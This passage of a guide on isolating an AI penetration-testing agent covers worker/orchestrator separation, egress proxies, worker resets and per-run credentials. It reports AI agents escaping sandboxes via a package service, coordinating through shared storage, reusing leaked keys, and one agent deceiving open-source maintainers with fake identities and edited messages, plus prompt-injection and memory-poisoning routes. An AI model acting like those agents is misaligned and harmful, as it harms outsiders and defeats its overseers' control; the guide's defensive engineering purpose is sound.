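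*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the diagnosis, though not the counts. The researchers examined four general-purpose agents that run on a user's own computer and found that several protections failed against even modest attackers. In all four agents, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. The researchers concluded that techniques long familiar from operating systems would remove many of the weaknesses.

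### Separating the orchestrator from the worker

One such technique separates the part of a system that decides from the part that acts. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common direction in recent research, under various names. Pasquini and colleagues develop it for penetration testing, assuming that the opponent already controls the worker.

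The shop's lab runs the model's commands in a disposable container, the worker, which holds Kali Linux, the testing tools and the files the agent produces. The shop treats everything in it as public and keeps passwords and keys elsewhere. Since the worker holds no secrets and is replaceable, Pasquini and colleagues see little security benefit in restricting which commands the model may run there or denying it administrator rights, provided the container has no other dangerous privileges. CrowdStrike is stricter even inside its virtual machines, where it runs containers without administrator rights and filters their requests to the kernel. These limits make unknown kernel flaws harder to exploit, so they seem worth adding wherever the tools allow it.

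The orchestrator goes on a separate system. It must hold secrets and start and stop workers, so an opponent who reaches it gains nearly everything. Pasquini and colleagues would accept an orchestrator that runs directly on the host but consider a separate container the safer default. The shop's lab could use a second virtual machine on a separate network. Only the orchestrator could open a connection between the two networks, and only to send a command and collect the output. The web page on which Lindqvist follows the test should still require a login, in case somebody gets the network rules wrong.

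The two systems share no folders, because someone could misplace a settings file in a shared folder, and that one mistake can be enough to give the worker control of the orchestrator. The agent's scripts and reports go through a single channel that the lab can inspect.

No code that the model has chosen should run on the orchestrator. AIRecon broke this rule with a tool that ran the model's Python code on the host, beside the orchestrator, although the model's other commands ran in a container. Even a simpler tool, such as one for saving reports, may let the model overwrite one of the orchestrator's settings files if it accepts any file name. The orchestrator can avoid this by choosing the name and folder itself.

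The worker's output still returns to the orchestrator, which must treat it as text and never insert it unchecked into a command, a database query or a page template. The orchestrator also has to keep that text separate from the user's messages when it passes both to the model. STRIX marked the boundary with ordinary text that a hostile worker could imitate, so part of a scan result could appear to the model as a message from its user. Model providers offer structured formats for tool results that avoid this confusion, though the model may still follow instructions inside a correctly labelled result.

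Anthropic arrived at a similar split for a more practical reason. Its office assistant, Claude Cowork, at first ran both the agent's loop and its commands inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. When the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop outside so that Claude could still respond and help with the fault, but kept code execution inside. It judged the effect on security minimal. One advantage of the original arrangement was that no process outside the sandbox had the authority to make an exception for the agent. An orchestrator outside the worker can have that authority, so the shop's lab should not include any option to run a command outside the sandbox.

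Pasquini and colleagues do not report attacking a finished system built to their design. The argument for the design is that it removes the faults they found, which is a good reason to adopt it but weaker evidence than a test. The design also leaves the shop exposed to a hijacked worker.

### Giving scanners the network access they need

Some of the excess privileges in the audit had a legitimate purpose. When an ordinary program sends data over a connection, the kernel writes the technical details of each packet. A scanner that tries to identify a machine's operating system has to write those details itself, because it sends unusual packets and compares the replies with the known patterns of different operating systems. This direct control over packets is called raw network access, and operating systems normally reserve it for privileged programs.

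The easy solution is to give the whole worker raw network access and the administrator rights that the scanner expects. Every other program on the worker then gets them too, including any that an attacker has planted. STRIX grants this access, and the researchers found no reliable way to escape from it to the host. But each additional privilege gives an attacker more to exploit, and raw access also lets a program send packets with a false sender address.

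Pasquini and colleagues point out that most testing tools work without special privileges and that a lab knows beforehand which ones need them. They propose a second, privileged worker that runs only those tools. The model cannot run commands there. It can only fill in a short form, which for the shop might look like this:

```yaml
port_scan:
  target: one address in 203.0.113.0/24
  ports: numbers from 1 to 65535, at most 1000 per request
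  detail: open_ports | service_versions | operating_system
  speed: slow | normal
```

A small program on the privileged worker checks the four values, rejects any that are invalid, and builds the scanner's command line itself. The form has no field for additional options because scanners such as nmap can run scripts during a scan, and a model that could choose the script could run any program on the privileged worker. The packets still leave through the egress proxy, which also blocks a well-formed request for the wrong address.

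The form does limit the test. If the agent has a good reason to use an unusual scanning technique, somebody at the lab has to add it to the form or run it by hand. The lab also has to write and maintain the checking program, which could contain mistakes. Because the form has only a few fields, though, a person can review the program in an afternoon, whereas nobody could review every command a general-purpose worker might run.

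The argument for a second worker is strongest when the workers are containers, because a container's privileges apply to the host's kernel. Privileges in a virtual machine apply to the guest's kernel and weaken the boundary with the host much less. A lab that uses virtual machines and has little time could postpone the second worker, but it would lack that worker's protection against forged sender addresses.

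### What NVIDIA requires and recommends

The chip company NVIDIA has published a list against which a lab can check its design. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* comes from the team that attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. It concerns programming agents on developers' computers, where there is much more to steal than on a disposable worker, but the controls carry over:

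| Control | NVIDIA's rating | On the shop's worker |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known-good destinations | Required | The egress proxy permits only the client's addresses |
| Block writing to files outside the agent's workspace | Required | The worker has its own disk and no host folders |
| Block all changes to the agent's configuration files | Required | These files are on the orchestrator |
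| Block reading files outside the workspace | Recommended | None of the lab's other files are on the worker |
| Put the whole tool in the sandbox, with everything it launches | Recommended | All commands run on a worker; the lab installs any orchestrator extensions by hand |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | The worker is a small virtual machine |
| Require approval every time an action would break the isolation | Recommended | Lindqvist decides each case, with no standing permission |
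| Supply secrets without showing them to the agent | Recommended | A separate service uses them on the agent's behalf |
| Stop code and secrets accumulating in the sandbox | Recommended | Each engagement gets a new worker |

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce such limits. Software that inspects the agent's requests can check the command that starts a program but cannot control what the program does next. An attacker can therefore use a permitted program to start a forbidden one, whereas rules in the operating system apply to both programs.

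Agent configuration files can contain commands that run automatically, often outside the sandbox. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, used to read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project, so hostile settings could run a command before the user had agreed to anything. Because of this risk, NVIDIA recommends a separate rule for these files. The agent may not change them, even with the user's approval, and a person who wants a change has to make it by hand.

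Security specialists differ on whether the worker needs its own kernel. Pasquini and colleagues consider containers practical and secure if the lab configures them well, while CrowdStrike insists on a virtual machine. The audit partly supports both positions. The documented escapes came from configuration mistakes, so properly configured containers would have prevented them. But the developers of several popular security tools made those mistakes, and a virtual machine would have reduced the damage from some of them, though not all. For example, PentestAgent let its worker write to a host folder from which the host later loaded settings, which would defeat a virtual machine too if the lab mounted the same folder in it.

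A virtual machine also makes monitoring harder. Companies often run security software that watches their computers for suspicious activity, and Anthropic's business customers found that theirs could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets them export event logs afterwards but admits that this is not live monitoring. The shop's lab has to send a record of the worker's activity to a system outside the lab.

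Whichever kind of sandbox the lab chooses, it should build as little of the sandbox as possible itself and use standard parts for the rest, because attackers have been testing those for years. Across its products, Anthropic found that standard parts such as gVisor and the hypervisor held up, while a proxy it had designed itself failed.

### Scoring the shop's worker

Two labs that describe their agents as "sandboxed" may mean very different things. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by georgebuilds, offers a common scale that divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. It separately scores how finely the lab can adjust each layer.

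The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, defines the five levels of strength. A layer scores 0 if nothing enforces it, 1 if the process inside can ignore or get around the restriction, and 2 if separate software enforces the restriction and only an outside operator can change it. It scores 3 if the kernel enforces the restriction and nobody can loosen it during the session, and 4 if hardware separates the worker from the host or the thing to be protected is absent from the worker. For isolation, a bare process scores 0, an ordinary container 2, a container with gVisor 3 and a small virtual machine 4. The guide has no entry for a separate physical computer.

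Here is how the shop's worker would score, next to a plain container with default settings on a tester's laptop:

| Layer | Container on a laptop | Shop's worker | Reason for the worker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolation from the host | 2 | 4 | Small virtual machine with its own kernel |
| 2. Limits on memory, processor and disk | 0 | 4 | Fixed when the virtual machine starts |
| 3. Access to files | 2 | 4 | Own disk, no host folders |
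| 4. Access to the network | 0 | 2 | Egress proxy outside the worker |
| 5. Handling of secrets | 1 | 4 | No secrets on the worker |
| 6. Control over actions | none | none | A person approves risky actions |
| 7. Record of activity | 1 | 2 | The orchestrator logs every command |

The network layer scores only 2 because Lindqvist can issue a new version of the scope during the test, and the guide reserves 3 for rules that nobody can relax. This doesn't justify changing the design, because the lab needs to be able to correct its scope. The sixth row is empty because the guide gives no score for human approval, where a person, not the sandbox, provides the control. Software that checked each action against detailed rules would score 2.

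The guide also has fixed rules for using the layer scores to judge protection against seven threats. To count as protected against escape, for instance, a sandbox needs at least 3 for isolation and 2 for resource limits. The laptop container doesn't fully meet the requirements for any of the seven. The shop's worker meets them for five: data theft, malicious software from outside suppliers, attacks on neighbouring systems, escape, and exhaustion of the host's resources. It is only partly protected against destructive actions and against changes that outlast the sandbox, in both cases because the sixth layer has no score.

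If the lab added the rule-checking software, the worker would count as protected against all seven, but that would overstate the shop's safety. The guide treats a network limit as half the protection for remote systems because it can keep the agent away from them. But the worker has to reach the shop's servers, so only the rules for individual actions would protect the order database. The taxonomy also has no separate layer for the connection between worker and orchestrator, where much of the damage in the audit occurred. A lab could score well on most layers and still load its orchestrator's settings from a folder that the worker can write to.

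The taxonomy is new, and its author invites corrections. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, dates the taxonomy to March 2026 and describes it as useful, but notes that nearly all the scores for the 26 products rated so far are based on reading documentation. The chief executive also regrets that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, or how soon a person hears of a problem. When the chief executive tried to score the OpenAI test environment from which models had broken into Hugging Face, the public reports lacked most of the necessary details.

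The shop worker's scores are preliminary by the guide's standard until the lab has tested them. The project supplies ast-probe, a program that runs inside a sandbox and checks all seven layers without destroying anything. It cannot detect monitoring outside the sandbox, and it sometimes misidentifies a virtual machine as an unprotected process, so a person has to interpret its results. The lab should run it before the engagement because its network tests contact public addresses outside the scope.

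### Resetting the worker between engagements

When the shop engagement ends on 15 January, the worker may contain customer records, working exploits and possibly an opponent's program. If the lab uses the same worker for its next client, the records could end up in that client's report, and the opponent could gain access to that client's network. Pasquini and colleagues advise rebuilding the worker for every new target but found that only a few of the audited systems enforced or even suggested this.

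A reset has to cover everything that the worker could influence and that remains after the worker is deleted. The researchers assumed a clean worker after each job, but their opponent could still keep a foothold in ten of the twelve agents. In RedAmon, for instance, the worker could write to a host folder containing program files that each new worker loaded when it started.

Many agents keep notes from one job to the next, or save instructions for tasks they expect to repeat. An opponent who plants a sentence in this text may get the next agent to run hostile code again, even on a worker that was clean when it started. This is less reliable than changing a program, because the model may not act on the sentence, but a search for malicious files will not find the planted sentence. A person can approve new saved instructions because they are rare, but agents write notes too often for that, and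 Pasquini and colleagues know of no automatic check that could reliably replace a person's judgement. They recommend sharing as little memory as possible between operations. For a lab with different clients, the simplest policy is to share none.

At the end of the shop engagement, the lab would stop the worker and save a copy of its disk if the contract calls for evidence. It would then delete the virtual machine, the agent's notes and any remaining temporary files. The lab would build the next worker from its master image, which no worker has ever been able to change. This is safer than cleaning up the old worker, because the lab does not have to know what an opponent changed. CrowdStrike also uses snapshots, which are saved states that a virtual machine can be returned to. The lab has to take the snapshot before the worker first contacts the target, because a later one might preserve an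 opponent's takeover of the worker.

The lab can test the reset procedure by leaving harmless markers on the worker, in the agent's notes and among the files that reach the orchestrator. After the reset, it starts a new worker and searches for the markers. If it finds one, an opponent's text or program could have survived in the same place.

The lab could also replace the worker after 17:00 on each of the five days, when the scope no longer allows the agent to exploit weaknesses. An opponent who got in on Monday would lose access to it that night. The agent would lose some unfinished work, and the orchestrator would have to keep enough of the agent's notes for it to continue on Tuesday. Those notes might lead the agent back to the bait, which would still be on the target, so someone should look at what the old worker downloaded and ran before starting the new one.

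## Restricting which networks the model can reach

Isolating the worker protects the lab's own computers. If the worker can still connect to any address, the lab also needs network restrictions to protect the payment provider and everyone else with a machine on the internet.

### Why a scope in the prompt is no boundary

The scope in the agent's instructions affects only the model's behavior. Any program on the worker, including one planted by an attacker, can try to open a connection regardless of those instructions.

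Checks on the model's requests leave the same gap, as the June audit found. RedAmon, for example, compares the target with a list of about 150 sensitive domains, such as government sites and banks, and uses a second language model to judge whether each tool call is in scope. Neither check covers the worker's traffic. Pasquini and colleagues add that the operator would probably not notice a hijacked worker attacking strangers, because the traffic appears only in the worker's raw system logs, which users of these agents don't normally read.

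The researchers therefore want the limit to apply to what the worker does, regardless of what the model requests, and only the user to be able to change it. The egress proxy enforces this limit for network traffic.

### One connection, from the worker to the shop

To fetch the shop's front page, a program on the worker first needs an address for shop.example.com. An ordinary computer would get it from a name server, which translates names into addresses, but the shop's worker cannot contact one. Lookups travel on to a server that the name's owner controls, so a worker that could look up any name could leak data to a stranger by putting it in the names. The program instead passes the name to the egress proxy and requests a connection.

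This request leaves the virtual machine and meets the host's firewall, a filter on network traffic. The firewall gives the worker a single route, to the egress proxy, and drops anything that tries to take another. The rule has to be on the host because a program with administrator rights on the worker could delete a rule stored on the worker. Many programs find a proxy through a setting on their own machine. TechRadar gives such settings as an example of the weakest kind of enforcement, since a program can ignore them. On the shop's worker, a program that ignores the setting still ends up at the egress proxy.

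The egress proxy runs on a separate machine and enforces the scope file. It looks for the requested name among the forbidden entries and then among the permitted ones, and it checks the date and hour. It then does its own lookup of the name and confirms that the address is in 203.0.113.0/24. It connects to that address without looking the name up again, because whoever controls the name could have changed the answer in between. Finally, it logs the decision and relays the data.

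A port scanner writes IP addresses directly into its packets instead of using domain names, so the egress proxy must be able to forward ordinary packets as well as web requests. The proxy checks the address on each one.

Pasquini and colleagues keep the network policy on the orchestrator, where the worker cannot reach it and the model cannot alter it directly. If the worker could edit the scope file, an attacker who took over the worker could simply add an address. If the model could edit it, an attacker could plant instructions to do so in a product review on the shop's site. The lab can also have the egress proxy reject any scope file whose fingerprint Lindqvist and Haddad have not signed, so that a fault in the orchestrator could not widen the scope either.

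GitLab, whose software-development platform runs coding agents, reads a project's network rules only from the main version of the project's files. If an agent edits the rules in its own working copy, the edit has no effect until somebody merges it.

GitLab's product can also lose its network restrictions without anyone noticing. If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because the job lacks the necessary privileges, the agent by default runs without it or its network rules, and the only sign is a warning in the log. A newer option makes the job fail instead, though GitLab cautions that it cannot guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own software image. The shop's lab needs the stricter behaviour from the start, so the worker should have no network access if the egress proxy crashes or cannot read the scope file.

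The lab should also look for exceptions built into its software. GitLab's sandbox always permits four destinations, including GitLab's own server, whatever the project's list contains.

### Three requests

Here is how the egress proxy would handle three connections that could easily come up on the first morning:

| Request from the worker | Entry in the scope file | Result of the proxy's lookup | Outcome |
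|---|---|---|---|
| shop.example.com | Permitted | 203.0.113.20, inside the range | The proxy connects |
| pay.example.net, the payment provider | Forbidden | No lookup | The proxy refuses, and the orchestrator stops the run |
| packages.example.org, a public package registry | None | No lookup | The proxy refuses, and the orchestrator stops the run |

The worker can contact the payment provider without the model requesting it, because a browser automatically loads the payment form from pay.example.net when it opens the shop's checkout page. As written, the scope file ends the run if the worker tries to reach an address outside the scope, so the test would end as soon as the agent opened the checkout. The lab can set the worker's browser to load material only from the shop, which keeps these harmless requests away from the egress proxy. An out-of-scope request that still reaches the proxy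 is then a good reason to end the run. The setting is not a security barrier, because another program can ignore it. In its report to the shop, the lab should mention that it tested the checkout only up to the point where the payment provider takes over.

A package registry is a public collection of software components. The agent may try to reach one because the worker lacks a scanner it needs. The lab should still block access, because the registry belongs to somebody else and many registries accept uploads as well as downloads. Mythos 5 published its malicious package in one. It is best for the lab to install every tool it expects the agent to need in the worker's master image. If the agent is likely to need more during the five days, the lab can run a mirror, which is its own copy of part of a registry.

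The mirror does not belong under "allowed" in the scope file, because the agent may attack everything listed there. It needs a separate entry:

```yaml
services:              # the worker may use these but never attack them
  packages.lab.test: { requests: downloads_only }
```

### A permitted service brings its own connections

Adding the mirror gives the worker only one new destination inside the lab, but the mirror runs software that may have flaws, and it may have its own internet connection. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) explains that people who write allowlists, or lists of permitted destinations, usually ask what data could leave through each entry. They should also ask what the entry can connect to, because anyone who takes over a permitted service can use its connections. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a package service they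 were permitted to use, and through it reached the internet and then Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI had installed that service partly as a precaution, and says it let agents install software without contacting public registries directly. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents' access to it was "entirely unnecessary". That may go too far for training runs in which agents have to install software as they work. But Keirstead has a good case for cybersecurity tests, because a lab mostly knows beforehand which tools they need. OpenAI removed the service from the affected environment after the incident.

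A lab can map everything its worker could reach by drawing an arrow from the worker to each system the worker can contact, then from each of those systems to everything they can contact, and so on. An opponent who can take over every system along a path can reach its end. In the shop engagement, arrows lead from the worker to the shop's servers and from there to the payment provider and much of the internet. The lab can block nearly all connections out of its own mirror, but it cannot block those out of the shop's servers.

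The best way to restrict a package mirror is to block all its outgoing connections. This works if the mirror holds only files the lab has already downloaded, which the lab can load from another machine the week before the engagement. Package services that fetch a component from the public registry when a user first requests it need an internet connection. If a lab can't do without fetching on demand, GitLab advises limiting the service to the registries it serves. An opponent who took over the service could then reach only those registries, which is a much smaller problem than reaching the whole internet.

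The mirror should also refuse everything except downloads. A worker doesn't need the pages where administrators create accounts, change settings or renew access rights in order to install software, so the egress proxy can block requests to them. The worker's account on the mirror should be read-only. OpenAI's agents could write to their package service with the ordinary password OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then restricted the kinds of request the agents could make, but within days the agents had found another way to leave data there. A mirror that cannot store anything the worker sends is therefore safer than one that blocks each known way of writing.

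GitLab's broadest advice is to treat any internal service that an untrusted program can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. Companies often leave internal services unpatched, or protect them with a standard password, because they assume only colleagues will use them. That assumption fails once the worker can connect. The lab would have to update the mirror as promptly as a public website, require a proper login for its administrators and keep other clients' files off it.

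The worker can reach the egress proxy, which has a connection to the outside. If an opponent took over the proxy, its rules would no longer protect anyone, so the lab should add an independent limit, for example on the router that connects the office to the internet. For the five days of the engagement, the router would let the proxy contact only 203.0.113.0/24 and the name server it uses. The two devices need separate administrator passwords so that one stolen password doesn't give access to both. OpenAI has adopted a similar arrangement for its high-risk work, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another in the surrounding infrastructure.

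Government advice also stresses sandbox controls. In October 2026, American agencies led by CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance for developers of the most advanced models. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests.

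### Keeping runs apart

A lab may run several agents on the same engagement, either at once or one after another. If they can all write to the same place, what one agent writes there can change what the others do.

In May 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run needed a file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in OpenAI's package service asking for it. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own. No one had planned this exchange, and at first it required no break-in because all the agents used the same password for the same storage. Later, agents running a different model found secret keys that earlier runs had left there and used them to regain administrator access.

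Hard tasks seem to have driven much of the exchange between the agents. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

Shared storage can make a rare failure common. Suppose a lab makes 100 runs, each with a 1% chance of finding a way out. If the runs are isolated, the lab should expect one escape. The chance that at least one run finds the way out is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the agent in that run could immediately tell all the others, the expected number of escapes would rise from 1 to about 63. This is an upper limit, since some runs would already have finished and some agents would ignore the message. Sharing also weakens the results, because five agents that report the same vulnerability in the shop provide five pieces of evidence only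 if they did not read one another's notes.

The shop's lab isolates its runs by giving each one a new worker with its own disk and accounts. The host's firewall blocks traffic between workers, and the mirror accepts no files from them. If one agent's result would help another, the orchestrator can pass it on after someone has inspected it.

The agents still share the shop itself. An agent that tests the review form leaves text on the site, which another agent may later read. If the first agent is already following planted instructions, it could spread them this way. Making the shop's database read-only would ruin the test, but the lab can run the agents one after another and delete their test entries in between, or have each agent mark its entries with a fixed code so that the orchestrator can filter them out.

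### Four degrees of internet access

The shop's worker needs only a few destinations, but some tests call for more and some for none:

| Access | What the agent can reach | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet | Machines inside the test network | Rehearsals and most capture-the-flag exercises | Tasks that depend on outside material become impossible |
| Recorded or simulated internet | Stored pages, and lab machines that stand in for outside sites | Tests in which research is part of the task | The copy has gaps, goes out of date and may look artificial |
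| Short list of destinations | Named systems, through the egress proxy | Live engagements under contract | Each destination has connections of its own |
| Supervised open access | The whole internet, while people or software watch | Rare studies of what a model could do with an attacker's full resources | Outsiders suffer if supervision fails |

A test can still be unsafe after the network connection is cut if the task requires that connection. The OpenAI agent that left a note for others was looking for a file that was not available in its run. When the lab checks that a task is solvable, it therefore has to do so offline too.

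A simulated internet can supply much of what is missing. The lab's own name server answers every lookup with the address of a lab machine, which then returns a stored or invented page. A simpler version would be enough for the shop's lab, because much of what a tester wants from the internet is reading material, such as manuals and notices of newly discovered vulnerabilities. The lab can copy these to the mirror each morning.

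The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI recommends moving through such levels in order. Testers would start with simulated networks and invented targets, then allow access to named destinations with decoy data. They would allow access to explicitly listed external systems only in exceptional cases, with a person approving any action that changes something and monitoring that can block an action before it has consequences. This is a commentator's untested proposal, but a serious incident in Britain supports its caution about open access.

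### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated company networks by having seven models try to break into them. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations.

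Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Such actions occurred in about 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 3% of Sol's 35. These percentages are a weak guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent and the runs were not independent. One agent had left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, along with accounts and files for them to reuse, and later agents found and used them.

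In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to persuade one of them to accept the code. When somebody objected in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admitted that several cases had come close to causing it, and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

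AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and none of the agents tried to break out, but no comparable barrier protected the maintainers of the software. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had no network restrictions and found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions.

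Other faults contributed. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet, because AISI had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. But some agents behaved the same way when they had all the information they needed, so the mistake does not fully explain the behaviour. AISI discovered the activity when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and it stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

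AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for cybersecurity tests, where access had been the default. It already restricted network access in its other kinds of test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet controls and introduced monitoring during runs. It was able to resume most of its work by 1 October.

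### Realistic tests and people who never agreed to them

AISI opened the connection because real attackers use the internet, which is much the same reason Irregular gives for wanting controlled internet access in some tests. A test without internet access may underestimate what a model can do, and the developer may then release the model with too few safeguards. This would again harm outsiders, and could harm far more of them.

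AISI's incident gives some support to this argument, because the open connection revealed behaviour that a closed test could have missed. AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way. A simulated internet contains only what its builders thought to include, and a team that did not expect an agent to deceive software maintainers would probably not have simulated any.

But the maintainers had not agreed to take part, and they could not have protected themselves by reading a contract or calling an emergency number. Diario TI likewise objects that the need for realism gives nobody permission to experiment on other people's systems. Once testers know about a behaviour, they can also study it without involving strangers, for example by building a copy of a code-sharing site and having staff play the maintainers.

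Irregular argues for controlled access, so its case depends on how well the controls work. Monitors have trouble telling forbidden attacks from permitted ones, and in Irregular's environments the harmful actions occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A supervisor watching for something so rare will sometimes catch it too late. An egress proxy with a short list of allowed destinations avoids this problem because it can block a connection regardless of the intention behind it. Irregular thinks that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents today but may not be enough for stronger models. If so, the case for open access will weaken as models improve, even though developers will be more eager to know what their models can do.

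A commercial lab has less reason to take the risk. The shop is paying to learn about its own weaknesses, and its live site makes the test realistic. Haddad can consent only to attacks on the shop's systems, so making the test more realistic would not make open access to any outside system lawful.

The lab may still face pressure to add a destination halfway through a test, for instance when the agent reports that it could prove a serious weakness by reaching one more server. Diario TI recommends that the people who design a test not be the only ones who can decide whether a connection stays open. In the shop engagement, Lindqvist already needs Haddad's consent to add an address. The lab should also let a colleague who is not working on the test cut the worker's connection without asking her first.

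## Giving the model its own identity and credentials

The agent's account determines what it can do on the systems that network rules let it contact. The quickest arrangement is to run the agent on a tester's computer, where the tester is already logged in to everything. NVIDIA points out that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as their user.

Suppose Lindqvist lets the agent work under her own login during the shop engagement. Her account has access to other clients' reports, the lab's code and its cloud storage. It can also edit the scope file, which the agent must not be able to change. On Wednesday a report for another client disappears from the lab's file server, and the log records the deletion under Lindqvist's account. She and the agent were both working at the time, so she can't tell from the log which of them deleted it. She could disable the account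 to be safe, but that would lock her out just when she has to stop the run.

An attacker who takes over an agent that uses a person's login can act as that person. In 2025, US government testers found a flaw in an agent product that let an attacker impersonate the user.

Shared credentials, long-lived tokens and overly broad permissions were problems before AI agents existed. Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI* calls them "unfinished homework" that gets worse as fast as an agent can act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants organisations to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to tie these to the person or system that operates it.

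### Impersonation and delegation

An agent that uses Lindqvist's login impersonates her, and every system it contacts records only her. Under delegation, she gives the agent some of her permissions, and the record shows both her and the agent.

Delegation usually works through an access token, a short signed file that a program presents instead of a password. In simplified form, the token with which the agent saves its notes on the lab's file server might look like this:

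```yaml
issued_by: login.lab.test
client_id: agent-7f3a91      # the agent
sub: ruth.lindqvist          # the person it acts for
aud: files.lab.test          # the only service that should accept the token
scope: add_files_to_web_shop
exp: 2027-01-11 11:00        # when it expires
```

This use of the client_id and sub fields comes from *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which combines existing standards without adding a new protocol. It requires the receiving service to consider both fields when deciding whether to allow an action. A service that checked only the sub field would again treat the agent as Lindqvist. The lab should set its services to allow an action only if both the agent and Lindqvist have permission for it.

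To create the token without giving the agent her password, Lindqvist logs in to the lab's login server in her browser and approves a list of permissions. The server sends a one-time code to the orchestrator, which authenticates as agent-7f3a91 and exchanges the code for the token.

The identity belongs to the software that runs the agent's loop. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to any credential, because a planted instruction could then make it reveal or use one.

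Kasselman and colleagues also distinguish a person's click from an authorisation. If Lindqvist presses "approve" on the orchestrator's web page, the file server cannot verify the click, and a compromised orchestrator could invent it. Her approval should instead cause the login server to issue a token for the approved action. They concede that the existing standard for asking a user in this way is poorly suited to questions that come up mid-task.

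### One identity per agent, engagement and run

If the lab uses one agent to scan the shop and another to draft the report, separate identities let Lindqvist stop the scanner without interrupting the report. A new identity for each engagement keeps the shop's files out of the next client's test. A new identity for each run lets the lab trace log entries to that run and prevents a stolen credential from working after the run ends.

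It is still an open question whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for public comment on it in a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. A temporary identity fits penetration testing better, because the contract ends on a known date and the agent's permissions should end with it.

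The lab can script most of the procedure:

1. Register the run. The script creates an identifier and records which agent, engagement and run it belongs to and that Lindqvist is responsible for it. Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, a proposal from an engineer at Anthropic, uses identifiers that carry no meaning and that nobody ever reassigns. A name like "web-shop-scanner" would tell outside services who the lab's client is, and a reused name would mix up two runs in the logs.

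2. Verify the software before issuing credentials. Anyone can type an identifier, so the agent also needs a cryptographic key to prove that the identifier is its own. The login server should accept the key only after checking that the request comes from the right machine and from an approved version of the orchestrator.

3. Open separate accounts. The agent gets its own cloud account and its own code-repository account, each with access to this engagement only. It also gets an empty browser profile, because a tester's everyday profile contains open sessions for email and much else. Its signing key marks files as the agent's work. Lindqvist signs with a different key after she has checked a file, so nobody can mistake the agent's signature for a review.

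4. Give every permission an end date. If the agent needs more access on Wednesday, Lindqvist can grant it for an hour or an afternoon.

5. Give each internal service its own key. RedAmon, one of the agents that Pasquini and colleagues audited, used one internal key for both its worker and its other services. That key bypassed the login checks of the whole web application, which did not check whose conversations or stored credentials a caller was requesting. Anyone who controlled the worker could read every user's data. Separate keys limit such a loss, provided each service also checks what the caller may see. A service should not pass on a token it has received, either. It can exchange the token for a new one that works only for the next step.

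6. Delete the accounts, end their sessions and revoke the keys when the engagement is over. The script then tries each old credential and confirms that it fails. The lab keeps the list of identifiers and the public half of the signing key, without which nobody could interpret the logs or verify the agent's files later.

Booth and colleagues also ask how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. In a penetration test this is the normal situation, since the lab cannot know on Monday what the agent will find on Wednesday. The lab can start with a short list and add to it, at the price of some waiting. For the shop, the starting list could be this:

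| Account or key | What it permits | Who holds the secret | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity for one run | Requesting tokens for the services below | Orchestrator | End of the run |
| Two test customers at the shop | Browsing, filling a basket, writing reviews | Credential broker | 15 January, 17:00 |
| Test employee at the shop | Viewing product administration pages | Credential broker | 15 January, 17:00 |
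| Package mirror | Downloads only | Credential broker | 15 January |
| Code repository | Adding files to the web-shop project | Credential broker | 15 January |
| Cloud storage | Adding evidence, without reading or deleting any | Credential broker | 15 January |
| Agent's signing key | Marking files as the agent's work | Credential broker | 15 January |
| Model provider's service | Calls to one model, up to a spending limit | Orchestrator | Lab replaces the key on 15 January |
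| Lindqvist's own login | Approvals, scope changes, stopping the run | Lindqvist | Never available to the agent |
| Payment provider, mail server, other clients | Nothing | Nobody on the project | Not applicable |

### How a credential broker handles one request

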